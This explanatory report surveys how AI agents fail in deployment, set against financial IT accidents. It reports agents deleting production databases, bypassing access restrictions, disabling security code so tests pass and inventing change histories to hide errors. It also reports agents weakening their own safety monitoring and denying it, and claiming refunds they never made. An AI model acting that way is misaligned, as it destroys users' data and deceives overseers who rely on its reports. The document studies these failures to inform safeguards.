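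The developer had connected the agent only about ten minutes earlier. According to Antipov, the agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer what it had done, the opposite of the behavior Abdelwahab describes, but the data was already gone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates the deletion to July 28 and says the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. One report places the deletion in early August, but Antipov's article appeared on July 30.

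Unlike PocketOS, this developer had deliberately given the agent access to the live database. In both cases, a valid request reached the wrong target and the software did not ask for confirmation. Prisma's documentation warned users not to give the same address for both databases. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that such warnings do not work on agents and that Prisma's newest version is safer because it has no shadow database. Madden was promoting that version, but removing the shadow database does prevent this particular mistake.

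Users have reported similar losses with other companies' models. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user running Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's coding tool Antigravity describes losing every table in a database when the agent tried to reset an administrator's password. This is one user's account, and its explanation of the cause comes from the agent.

An agent's involvement is much less certain in the October 2026 loss of a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding the edited episodes and that the agent had deleted them. Örn (2026) repeated the claim in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, along with an estimate that many hundreds of days of work were lost. TV4, the broadcaster, at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it did not know of any AI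 involvement.

TV4 then investigated and concluded that human error had caused the deletion, with no AI involved, as Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. The broadcaster has an interest in how the public sees the incident, but a statement from its named programme director is better evidence than unconfirmed claims from anonymous sources. This case should not count as an agent failure unless new evidence appears. Some coverage still presented it as one, including Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, which stated that an agent had deleted the edit and then reported TV4's denial.

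The mistaken deletion of the edit caused a delay of months because a backup failed, regardless of who deleted it. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again, but TV4 had to move the November premiere to 2027. An agent, an employee or a faulty disk could cause the same loss, and a working backup would help in each case.

Copies in several regions protect data against a fire or power cut in one of them, but a system that keeps the copies identical will also copy a deletion. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of the Australian pension fund UniSuper, in an incident that did not involve an AI agent. Google kept copies in more than one region, but the deletion removed them all. UniSuper had separate backups elsewhere, which The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* describes as a wise precaution, but members still could not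 see their balances for a few weeks.

### Severe incidents in coding assistants

A few widely reported cases cannot show which tasks most often lead to serious harm. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) examined a larger set of complaints about coding assistants in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, first released in May. They collected 16,586 issues (problem reports filed by users) from the pages of 13 AI systems, including Claude Code, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates. Human reviewers then confirmed 547 safety failures, excluding setup errors, feature requests and bugs with no practical effect.

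The study covers harm from agents' ordinary work, not from attacks. In 221 incidents (40.4%), the agent broke an explicit instruction. It destroyed data, code or files without permission in 134 (24.5%) and got around access restrictions in 100 (18.3%). An incident could fall into more than one group.

In an incident like the PocketOS case, a developer asked an agent to find out why a service was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's computer for credentials and found secret ones in a settings file. It then used them in a request, which exposed them in an outside service's logs.

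Al Hasan and Biswas scored each incident for the damage and the work needed to repair it:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5, critical | Immediate harm that cannot be undone | The agent deletes more than 3,000 lines of working code |
| 4, high | Severe harm that people can repair with extensive work | The agent invents a history of code changes to hide its errors |
| 3, medium | The system gets worse without any warning | The agent disables security code so that tests pass |
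| 2, low | The code becomes harder to maintain | The agent rewrites code for no good reason |
| 1, negligible | A trivial matter of style | The agent formats code untidily |

They scored 150 incidents as critical and 176 as high, which together make up 59.6% of the total. A critical incident can still cost little. In one, an agent set up a cloud database costing $375 a month for a tiny data set, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30 in total. The agent wasted less than one cent a minute for roughly 260,000 minutes, while Knight's router lost, on average, more than $2,400 every fiftieth of a second.

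Severe incidents were concentrated in tasks that change the state of a system. Fixing bugs and setting up or configuring software accounted for over 65% of all incidents. Of the bug-fixing incidents, 65.1% scored 4 or 5, as did 68.4% of those in setup and configuration. The share was below half for documentation and optimisation.

These are shares of reported incidents, and they do not show how often agents fail. Developers may ask agents to fix bugs more often than to write documentation, and people are more likely to report a deleted database than a clumsy sentence. Al Hasan and Biswas did not count the tasks that went well, so their data do not support their conclusion that giving an agent the power to change code significantly increases the likelihood of a safety failure.

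The difference in severity is more informative, since it compares incidents that someone had already reported. Part of that difference follows from the scale, though, because an agent that only reads files cannot delete them and so has fewer ways to reach a score of 5. Optimisation also accounts for only 18 incidents, and it is a poor example of a read-only task because it often requires changing code. The finding still supports tighter permissions for agents that can change live systems, and such limits would have helped PocketOS.

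The reports contain less evidence about retries. Only two of the 547 incidents involved an agent stuck in a loop of failed tool calls. In another incident, an agent noticed that a process was overloading the computer and made the problem worse by starting more servers. Endless retries may rarely cause serious harm in coding, or users may see them as an annoyance rather than a safety problem. Coding assistants also seldom make payments, where each repeated request can cost money.

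Most reports did not include a record of the agent's internal steps, so Al Hasan and Biswas could not tell how many failures came from the model. They examined 15 incidents more closely and attributed nine to the model and six to the software around it.

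## Whether the fault lies in the model or around it

Many failures are harder to attribute to either the model or the software around it than the 15 that Al Hasan and Biswas examined closely. The shop refunded only 80 cents for $80 headphones because the tool description was outdated and the agent also did not catch the error; both faults were necessary.

### A test with two questions

Two questions help show what the model and the boundary each contributed to an incident. The boundary question is whether the harm would still have happened if the same model had worked with a flawless boundary. The expert question is whether it would still have happened if a careful human expert had replaced the model and the boundary had stayed the same.

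A flawless boundary works as described, grants no more permission than the task needs and reports every failure explicitly. It can still reject a request. The expert has the same instructions, tools and information as the model, but works at a human pace.

| Case | Harm with a flawless boundary? | Harm with a careful expert? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sends retail orders to Knight's eighth server (hypothetical) | No | Yes |
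| The shop's agent refunds 80 cents | No | Perhaps not |
| An agent adds up half a sales table and reports the total | No | Perhaps not |
| An agent deletes PocketOS's database | Probably not | No |
| An airline's agent reports a refund it never made | Yes | No |

An expert who sent the same orders to Knight's router would have set off the same trades, so the boundary was at fault. The airline's agent claimed to have taken an action it had not taken, and repairing the booking system would not have changed that. In the other three cases, a better boundary would probably have prevented the harm, and a careful expert might have too.

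Assigning a percentage of such harm to each side makes little sense. Suppose the shop's records show a wrong price for 10 refunds in every 1,000, and the agent misses four of them, about the rate in Kraishan's trials. The shop then pays four wrong refunds. Halving either the number of wrong prices or the share the agent misses would cut this to two.

It is often uncertain whether an expert with the same access would have done better than the agent, because that depends on what a careful person would have thought to check. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) followed Claude Code as it diagnosed database faults in a live messaging system at a large technology company. Five of the incidents depended on the timing of simultaneous operations, and in all five the agent lacked access to information it needed. Its wrong guesses were reasonable inferences from what it could see,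 but the team had to release the software again after each one. An expert might have guessed the same way, or might have asked a colleague for the missing logs first.

Both questions are also about events that did not happen, and researchers usually answer such questions by reading the agent's record afterward. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that this cannot establish a cause, and that researchers should instead restore the agent and its systems to a saved point, change only the part of the agent's history they suspect, and let the same agent continue. For the paper, two AI models reviewed 41 studies of agent failures. One model found a single study that had restored a saved state and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

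The boundary question is easier to test this way, because an engineer can repair a tool and run the same model again. Testing the expert question properly means paying people to do the agent's work. Changing the model is a cheaper substitute. *ProbeAgent* (2026) compared pairs of agents that differed only in model version or harness, and found that some specific errors persisted after the change. An error that persists after a change of model may come from the agent's surroundings, but it may also be a weakness that both models share.

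### What counts of faults can show

Shah and colleagues measured where faults occur in the software that agents run on. They collected 13,602 bug reports and code changes from 40 GitHub projects and drew a random sample of 385, balanced across project types. Two researchers read and classified each one.

| Group | Faults | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and control | 86 | Wrong model settings, steps that run twice or never stop |
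| Context and memory | 67 | Data that the software misread or stored wrongly |
| Tooling and integration | 62 | Wrong addresses, credentials, file locations or tool arguments |
| Infrastructure | 155 | Packages that will not install, errors that the software hides |

The four groups add up to 370, not 385. Tooling and infrastructure account for 217 of the 370, or 59%, which seems to support the view that most faults are in the systems around the model.

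The group names, however, are a poor guide to where the fault lies. Of the 155 infrastructure faults, 72 involved installing or updating software packages, and many of these only stop an agent from starting. Few of the faults in the "reasoning" group involved how models reason. More than half were errors in the connection between the agent's software and the model's provider, such as a wrong address or a miscounted text length.

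None of the study's 12 root causes is poor judgement by a model, largely because of how the researchers chose their sample. They wanted resolved faults, so they used closed reports and accepted code changes. A developer can fix a wrong address by changing the project's code, but usually cannot fix a model's judgement that way. The researchers also excluded problems that nobody could reproduce. If a model makes a bad decision once in 20 attempts, developers may never reproduce it.

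The sample also leaned toward tools for building agents, with 234 faults from frameworks (kits of reusable code) and only 37 from finished applications. One of the 145 developers who reviewed the categories commented that many of the failures they saw involved output that looked correct but was logically wrong. The study shows that faults at boundaries are common in agent software, but not that they outnumber the model's own mistakes.

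Vardhan (2026) claims in *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures* that most real-world AI failures originate outside the model, but gives no data. Vardhan also defines reliability as model quality multiplied by system integrity. Under that definition, a failure will often require a weakness in both, which makes it hard to attribute most failures to only one of them.

Records from a working system can include faults that never appear in a bug report. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent of the same name that has run since August 2026 with live market prices and simulated money. Ordinary code watches prices and carries out the trading rules. Claude models talk with the operator, review each day's trading and propose changes to the rules.

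Zhang lists 20 defects and incidents. Reviewers caught 13 of them before release, and one entry is a design decision that closed a gap the review had found. The other six occurred in live operation:

| What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Four trading strategies still had the status "draft", so for days nothing monitored them | The operator noticed |
| A screen showed the time the system sent an order as the time the trade took place | The operator noticed |
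| The broker's system reported success without an order number, and AllPath recorded trades that never existed | The operator noticed |
| A program that AllPath relied on disappeared, and attempts to close an option position failed for two and a half hours | Code contained it |
| The price feed sent a closing price that was not a usable number | Code caught it |
| A model wrote an analysis that the software could not read | Code caught it |

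Only the last of these began with a model's output. Developers usually test trading agents with a backtest, which applies a strategy to past prices. Zhang writes that none of the six would have appeared in one. A backtest doesn't involve a broker that could send a misleading reply or an operator who could misread a screen.

The order number missing from the broker's reply is a silent failure of the kind that can mislead an agent. The reply had the web status code for success, so AllPath marked five single-use rules as used, although no trade had taken place. A careful expert in the model's place would not have prevented this, because ordinary code sent the orders. AllPath now treats a reply without an order number as an error.

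These six incidents probably understate the model's share of the fault. AllPath's design kept the models from placing orders directly, which left them fewer ways to cause an incident. But for five weeks, the system applied the agent's nightly rule changes without anyone's approval. The agent added 19 rules in that time, and the operator later removed 11 of them, typically after about eight days. As Zhang points out, a removed rule was not necessarily bad. Any that were bad would be errors of judgement that the list of incidents leaves out. The study also covers only seven and a half weeks and a single operator, who is its first author.

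### When the tools work and the agent still fails

In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 100 tasks typical of junior investment bankers, such as building a spreadsheet to show whether a merger would raise a company's earnings per share. The bankers who wrote the tasks also completed them with the tools and data that the agents would have, which came close to an experimental test of whether experts could do the work under the same conditions. The bankers took five hours on average, and they had some advantage because each task resembled one that its author had done at work.

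GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models, failed nearly half of the grading criteria, and the bankers judged none of its work ready to send to a client. Stronger models have since appeared, so these scores are a poor guide to the best agents now. But the way the agents failed still shows what can go wrong when the boundary works properly.

In one task, an agent running GPT-5.4 had to compare a company's bonds with those of FedEx, Amazon and two other logistics firms. It tried to download five of the company's regulatory filings, and four of the requests failed. The error message included instructions to check the identification numbers and use a tool that lists the available filings. The agent had used this tool successfully earlier in the task.

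Instead of following these instructions, the agent sent the same failing request four more times and got the same error each time. It then carried on with the one document it had and declared the task complete, although most of the bond data was missing.

The boundary worked well in this case. It returned an explicit failure message that included a remedy the agent knew how to use. A flawless boundary would therefore not have prevented the harm, but a careful expert in the agent's place would have. A harness could have blocked the repeated requests, but that would have compensated for the model's mistake rather than fixed a fault in the harness.

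Another GPT-5.4 agent received the same error while looking for data on an experimental drug. This one did use the listing tool and found no filings. Although it had written that it wanted a firmer source to avoid relying only on memory, it then wrote a program that put specific clinical trial results into a presentation without any source.

The most common pattern, which Lau and colleagues found in 41% of the failures they classified, involved the agents' own code. In one case, also a loud failure, an agent called a function that does not exist, and the program stopped with an error. The agent deleted the line that caused the error without replacing it and submitted slides with unformatted tables.

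Changing the harness made little difference to the quality of the work. Across three harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2 out of 100, and GPT-5.2 between 54.5 and 56.7. This suggests that the models' abilities limited the results. However, all three harnesses connected to the same tools and data, so the experiment did not test whether better tools would have improved the scores.

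Other studies describe agents that recognised a problem and went ahead regardless. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a model noticed that it lacked the word-counting tool its task required, told the user, and then completed the later steps anyway. *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports that models often assume a system is empty or in its default state without checking. The false assumption comes from the model itself, so the error doesn't require an outdated document. GPT-5 was especially prone to explaining a failure away when it could have tried another approach.

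In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Agents may even give up a correct answer because a tool contradicts it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools: a web search, a second AI model that summarised documents, and a program that ran calculations. They replaced the relevant part of each tool's result with a plausible wrong value. They then measured how often each model gave that wrong value on questions it had answered correctly without any tool.

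| Tool | Correct answers replaced by the tool's wrong one |
|---|---|
| Web search | 56.4% |
| Calculation | 33.5% |
| Document summary | 26.8% |

Trusting a search over memory is often sensible, since the answer may have changed. Many of the false answers had once been true, such as the name of a former German chancellor. But the models gave up correct answers more than half the time even on facts that never change. All 14 knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named a monkey, Albert II, after reading altered search results.

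The agents' written reasoning sometimes questioned a result and even stated the correct answer, but they still passed on the wrong one and rarely warned the user. Other agents similarly reported a value after a harness had warned them about it. In 12.6% of cases, the agents accepted a search result that was the wrong kind of answer, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor. The agent and the search tool both contributed to these errors, since a working tool would not have returned such an answer and a careful expert would not have repeated it.

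### Whether better models will remove the problem

If poor judgement is part of the cause, better models should help. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined this with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 165 research and file-handling tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline. The researchers measured reliability separately from accuracy because an agent that does well on average can still be unpredictable.

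One of their measures is consistency. Each model attempted every task five times. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded, the score for that task is:

**Consistency = (2*p* − 1)²**

An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because both are predictable. An agent that succeeds four times out of five (*p* = 0.8) scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04.

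Consistency was low for all the models, and newer ones did not reliably do better. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task and does not always choose the same one. Overall reliability, which also covers how well an agent handles disruptions and predicts its own chance of success, improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains in the customer-service tasks and almost none in the others. If an agent handles a difficult refund correctly once, that is therefore only weak evidence that it will do so the next day.

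The models coped well with technical faults. Rabanser and colleagues introduced errors such as timeouts and failed logins with a probability of 20%, then divided the models' accuracy with these errors by their normal accuracy. Most models scored close to the maximum of 1. They did about as well when fields were renamed or date formats changed. This fits the earlier findings that agents notice most explicit errors and lose little accuracy to renamed parameters. But the changes in format did not alter the data's meaning, and the main examples of faults were visible, so the high scores are not evidence that agents can handle a plausible wrong value.

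Newer models also broke far fewer of the airline's rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. Serious violations were rare, and the most common kind in every model was a wrong charge or refund. These results suggest that models' judgement is improving, but unevenly. They come from only two sets of tasks, each run with one harness, and several newer models have appeared since.

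Stronger models might also rely on their tools more, which would cancel some of the benefit. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found this trend among small Qwen models. The models had to sort research papers by subject, using a tool that predicted the subject partly from citations. A model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) gave the same answer as the tool 60% of the time, while a model with 7 billion did so 98% of the time. The larger model could also get a score that flagged doubtful predictions, but in 83% of cases it made a single request and accepted the answer.

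This is weak evidence about leading models, which are far larger. The agents had instructions to consult the tool, and it was much more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter model alone, so following it was usually the better choice. The smallest models may have disagreed with the tool because they could not use its answer properly, rather than out of scepticism.

Yang and colleagues found the opposite trend in a wider range of models. Larger models generally accepted fewer wrong results than smaller ones from the same family. In one exception, the larger of two open-weight OpenAI models accepted 58.0% of wrong results from the calculation tool, and the smaller one accepted 54.6%. On a subset of questions from the search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still accepted about half of the plausible wrong values, and abandoned between 33% and 40% of the answers they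 had got right without the tool.

Capability and scepticism may therefore improve at different rates. Training a model to reason for longer does not guarantee more scepticism, since Kraishan's reasoning models noticed fewer faults than the standard ones. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that agents of different sizes fail in different ways when a tool misleads them, and that persistently misleading results can leave an agent worse off than no results at all. When Yang and colleagues gave six models tasks that combined a lookup with a calculation, accuracy was above 98% with correct tools and between 20% and 26% when both tools returned wrong values.

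*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* concludes that how an agent fails depends more on the kind of fault than on the model. The model still mattered a good deal, as between 6% and 26% of faulty runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact, depending on the model. Switching to a better model could considerably reduce a firm's errors but would not eliminate them.

It might also use the better model for more work. In the earlier example, the shop's agent missed four out of ten wrong prices and paid four wrong refunds in every 1,000. A model that missed two out of ten would pay two wrong refunds in every 1,000. If the shop then gave it five times as many refunds to handle, the number of wrong ones would rise from four to ten. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that act without human approval, partly because no one catches the remaining errors.

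A capable model can sometimes find a boundary fault before it does harm. In AllPath's first change to its own rules, the agent noticed that one strategy expressed its limits as percentages, while the system measured positions as fractions of the portfolio. One rule allowed buying as long as the position was below 12, meaning 12%, but the whole portfolio counted as 1, so the limit had no effect. The agent proposed a correction and the operator approved it. This was the same kind of mismatch as the shop's dollars and cents, and here the model's judgement caught it. But the agent also reviewed AllPath's records on the nights after the broker's misleading replies, and the operator, not the agent, found the trades that had never taken place.

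## What financial accident records can show about AI agents

The financial disasters described so far involved no AI. Applying them to agents takes an argument in four steps:

1. Faults at the boundaries between systems caused these disasters.
2. AI agents act through similar boundaries.
3. Agents will therefore fail in similar ways.
4. Similar remedies will therefore help.

The second step is easy to accept because the shop's refund agent uses the same kinds of databases, credentials and payment services as older software. The other three steps need more support.

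### What an enforcement order leaves out

The best-known record is the SEC's order against Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after its router started a retired function. John Allspaw, a web operations engineer, argued in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* that engineers should not read the order as a post-mortem, a report that explains a failure to help an organisation prevent another. The SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with SEC rules. US aviation has separate bodies to enforce rules and investigate accidents, but electronic trading had only the SEC.

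Allspaw objects most to statements about what Knight failed to do. No second technician checked the installation, but this does not explain why the first one believed that all eight servers had the new code. People usually do what makes sense given their goals and what they can see at the time, which safety researchers call local rationality. An investigator would have asked why the technician was confident, whether staff had received the "Power Peg disabled" emails before, and which signs led the team to uninstall the new code.

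Which remedy would work depends on why the technician missed a server, and the order doesn't show why. If the installation tool had wrongly reported success on all eight servers, a second technician might have read the same report and agreed. If the tool had shown the missing server and the technician was in a hurry, a second look would probably have helped.

Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. Warning signs look more obvious afterward (hindsight bias), and a decision looks worse if it ended badly (outcome bias). Allspaw asks whether readers would think Knight was just as careless if it had lost $1,000.

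One reader replied on Kitchen Soap that the SEC was not judging Knight by hindsight, because its 2010 rule already required limits on outgoing orders. Allspaw answered that the rule requires only "appropriate" limits, which ten trading firms would define in ten ways. The reader's argument is stronger because, although firms may disagree about the right limit, Knight had not connected even its own $2 million limit to anything that could stop the router.

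Another commenter, Richard Cook, doubted that a neutral account is possible, since experiments show that hindsight bias persists even when people know about it. Investigators also tend to list only causes that someone could change, which is why gravity is not listed as a cause in air accident reports.

The SEC's order is therefore better evidence about Knight's software than about its staff. Trading records can establish that 212 orders became more than 4 million trades, and a program that compared the two numbers could have stopped the router regardless of what the staff believed. Allspaw goes too far in rejecting the SEC's order as a guide to prevention, but he is right that it cannot show what a second technician would have noticed.

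The criticism applies less to some other records. In the Horizon case, each side could challenge the other's expert, and the directors who investigated the Tokyo Stock Exchange aimed to find a cause. But the regulators' notices on TSB, like the Knight order, describe breaches of rules.

### Famous disasters and missing counts

Regulators write detailed accounts only of failures that come to their attention, and the famous ones involve large losses. Nobody has counted the faulty boundaries that did no harm, so these accounts can't show how often such faults lead to losses. If one firm lost $460 million because a reused flag started retired code, the public record would look the same whether 10,000 firms had such code or only ten, although the risk to each firm would be a thousand times greater if there were only ten.

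Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, show what can go wrong without such a count. They divide the expected loss from an automated decision into three factors:

**Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]**

P(F) is the probability of a failure, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation, and E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs. For Knight, the paper uses a loss of $440 million, a 0.9 probability of harm and a maximum exposure of $500 million. Solving $440 million = P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million gives P(F) ≈ 0.98, which the paper describes as near-certain failure in each deployment.

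It is a mistake to treat the loss from a single deployment, chosen because it was a disaster, as the expected loss. Expected loss is an average over many deployments, and one chosen for its bad outcome can't show how common such outcomes are.

The error changes how much a safeguard appears to be worth. Srivastava and Sah assume that closer oversight would cut the probability of harm from 0.9 to 0.15. With their failure rate, this saves an average of about $370 million per deployment. If one deployment in 10,000 fails, the average saving is $37,500, and oversight costing $1 million a year would pay for itself only at a firm with at least 27 deployments a year. The Knight case alone cannot show whether the safeguard is worth buying.

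*Everything but the Software* (Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin, 2026) uses Knight only as a reminder that programs inherited old faults long before coding agents existed. In the study's 315 runs, models added ten features in turn to a small Python program, and hidden tests checked whether earlier features still worked. The researchers had suspected that damage would build up, but only one run ended with something that had worked before still broken. The study tested only one program, and its protected tests may have helped keep the damage low. Unlike accident records, though, its count includes the runs in which nothing went wrong.

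A firm's own years without an accident are also weak evidence of safety. Power Peg sat on Knight's servers for years without causing trouble. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies to AI an idea from research on the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster: when people repeatedly break a safety norm without a disaster, they come to see the practice as normal.

### Fixed rules and improvising agents

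Knight's router followed fixed rules. An agent chooses its next step after reading whatever it receives, and the differences can work in either direction:

| Difference | How it can reduce harm | How it can increase harm |
|---|---|---|
| An agent varies its response | It may try another route where a program would repeat an error | A successful test says less about the next run |
| It reads ordinary language | It can understand a warning in an email | It can follow an outdated manual or a false headline |
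| It may notice a fault | It can stop and ask | It may notice and tell nobody |
| It may work around a fault | It finishes the job despite a broken tool | It may use access that nobody meant it to have |
| It takes longer to decide | People have more time to step in | Controls designed for sudden crashes may miss a slower one |

Engineers in safety-critical fields treat the first difference as a drawback. Rabanser and colleagues note that flight software and reactor protection systems must respond the same way every time.

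An agent's largest advantage over a fixed program could be its ability to notice a fault. A fixed program that keeps buying after an order is full can't detect the error, but an agent that saw the totals might. It would also have to tell someone. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents as members of an organisation, includes a category of failure in which the agent saw a fault but never told the person who had to act on it. As with Knight's 97 unread emails, the warning would not reach the people who needed it, although in Knight's case it was at least sent.

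### Testing old remedies on trading agents

Experiments can test the last step of the argument, that old remedies will help. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested several remedies on simulated traders. They first gave three models 300 shares and showed them real past hoaxes. All three sold all their shares after seeing a fake press release from 2000, which had cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes.

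The models responded differently to two other hoaxes, a tweet from a hacked news account and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. DeepSeek-V4-flash and Gemini-3.5-flash sold in at least 90% of decisions on each. GPT-5.6-luna kept its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually because the news was unconfirmed, which would not have stopped a fixed trading rule from selling. But GPT-5.6-luna sold in 77% of cases when given an invented headline about an SEC investigation of the company.

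Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents that behaved like these models into a simulated market for one stock. Each agent made a decision every four minutes. The table gives the average of the deepest price falls with 400 agents based on DeepSeek:

| Control | After a fake headline | In a crash that began elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| The pause US exchanges apply to large stocks | 8.2% | 12.9% |
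| A limit that stops an agent from trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| An automatic freeze on agents' orders after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |

Without any agents, the second crash would have been 9.2% deep, so the last two controls removed everything the agents had added to it.

The exchange's trading pause compares the current price with the average price over the previous five minutes. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, slowly enough that the average fell along with the price, so the pause never started in 300 runs with the fake headline.

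Stop-loss orders, another familiar remedy, made matters worse. A stop-loss order automatically sells a holding once its price falls to a set level. When each agent had one set at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. The first automatic sales lowered the price enough to trigger other agents' orders, and those sales triggered more. The 3% limit in the table helped because it stopped an agent without selling its shares.

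Some forms of automatic limits outside the model therefore worked with AI agents as they had in older trading systems, but others did not. The results depend on the assumptions the researchers made when they built the market. When 400 agents traded on different schedules, they crashed the price after the fake headline in 13% of runs, compared with every run in the main setup. The agents were also reacting to false news and falling prices, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about broken interfaces.

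### Claims of identical structure

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, compare agents with six earlier incidents, which they sort into four overlapping failure modes:

| Failure mode | Incidents |
|---|---|
| One point of failure | KFC's UK deliveries, Boeing 737 MAX |
| No full list of systems or settings | Equifax, TSB |
| Untested change | Knight Capital, TSB, KFC |
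| One unchecked source of data | Boeing 737 MAX, India's Aadhaar identity system |

They write that the governance failure in these cases is "identical in structure" to that of an agent that makes a tool call based on a poisoned document (one an attacker has altered). For all these failures, they propose never taking a consequential action based on a single unverified input.

The comparison fits the Boeing 737 MAX well. Its flight control software pushed the nose down because of wrong readings from one of the aircraft's two sensors, and 346 people died in two crashes. Comparing the sensors would have exposed the disagreement. Aadhaar fits in part, since some households lost food rations when a fingerprint reader did not recognise them and they had no other way to prove who they were.

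Checking inputs against a second source would not have prevented Knight's losses, because the 212 customer orders were genuine and the router would still have bought too many shares. TSB's customers also sent valid requests, which its equipment passed to the wrong data centre. KFC moved its deliveries to a single new depot that could not supply its restaurants, and Equifax lost data to attackers who got in through software it had not updated. Neither of these last two failures started with a false input that a second source would have corrected.

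The six cases share a general pattern, in which a weakness in one part of a system caused harm elsewhere and nothing stopped it in between. Most accidents fit that pattern, and it does not indicate which check to build. The four failure modes are more useful than the claim that the cases have identical structure, because they separate faults that need different repairs. Only two of the six, Knight and TSB, are financial IT failures, so the list adds little to the evidence from finance.

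*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) stretches the comparison further by calling three cases "AI system failures": a lawyer's use of court cases invented by ChatGPT; an Air Canada chatbot's false promise of a refund; and Horizon, an accounting system with no AI. Bajaj argues that in each case the checks could not tell a failure from normal operation. That was true for the sub-postmasters, but Fujitsu had audit data and fault reports that showed errors. A better detector would not have helped much while the people with that evidence were blaming the branches.

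Bajaj also reports that 53% of 36 public incidents were silent. This cannot be the share of all failures that are silent, because silent failures that nobody discovers do not appear in court documents or company reports.

Wang and Saxena compare Knight's retired function, Power Peg, with inactive code in published trading agents, such as a cautious trading mode that is switched off in one agent's released program. The comparison is weak, because Power Peg was a dangerous function that could still run, whereas the agent lacks a protection that its users may think they have. Their stronger comparison is that Knight had no automatic limit that could stop its router, and none of the seven released programs they examined enforces a loss or position limit outside the model.

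### Normal accidents and high reliability

Even accurate accident records don't show whether better management could have prevented the accidents. Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one part's output feeds directly into the next, which leaves little time to intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add interactions of their own.

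High reliability theory grew out of studies of organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organisations look for small failures, distrust simple explanations, watch daily operations closely, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the person with the most expertise take charge in an emergency.

*Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) applies both theories to trading by computer programs, using 189 interviews and fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London trading firm. Min and Borch note that most of the organisations in the reliability studies were public bodies that faced little competition. Researchers also chose those organisations for their good records, so the studies have the opposite selection bias to accident reports.

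The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, fits Perrow's theory. A program began selling 75,000 futures contracts worth $4.1 billion for one investor. Other programs treated the selling as a sign that prices would fall further and sold too. US markets lost about $1 trillion in value in under half an hour, then recovered.

Tyler Capital is the study's example of high reliability. In February 2017, a ship's anchor cut both of the undersea cables the firm used to monitor its trading in Chicago. The trading program was still working and staff had a slower way to monitor it, but they decided this was not good enough and shut the program down. Their response took almost 30 minutes, while Knight's entire disaster lasted 45. Tyler's staff would probably have acted faster if the program had been losing money, but even a firm with good habits needs automatic controls.

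Careful firms can also make a market less stable. During the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange's public price data ran more than 20 seconds late for some stocks. Many firms' programs stopped trading because this data did not match their faster private data. This was prudent for each firm but left fewer buyers as prices fell. Regulators did not consider these pauses a main cause of the crash, though later researchers have argued that the pauses were important. Min and Borch conclude that trading firms should adopt high reliability practices and that regulators also need to deal with the connections between firms.

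Whether Perrow's theory applies to a particular agent depends on how the firm has connected it. The refund agent is tightly coupled to customers' accounts if it pays by instant transfer, and loosely coupled if its refunds wait overnight for a person to review. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who applies the theory to an AI deployment has to describe the interactions involved.

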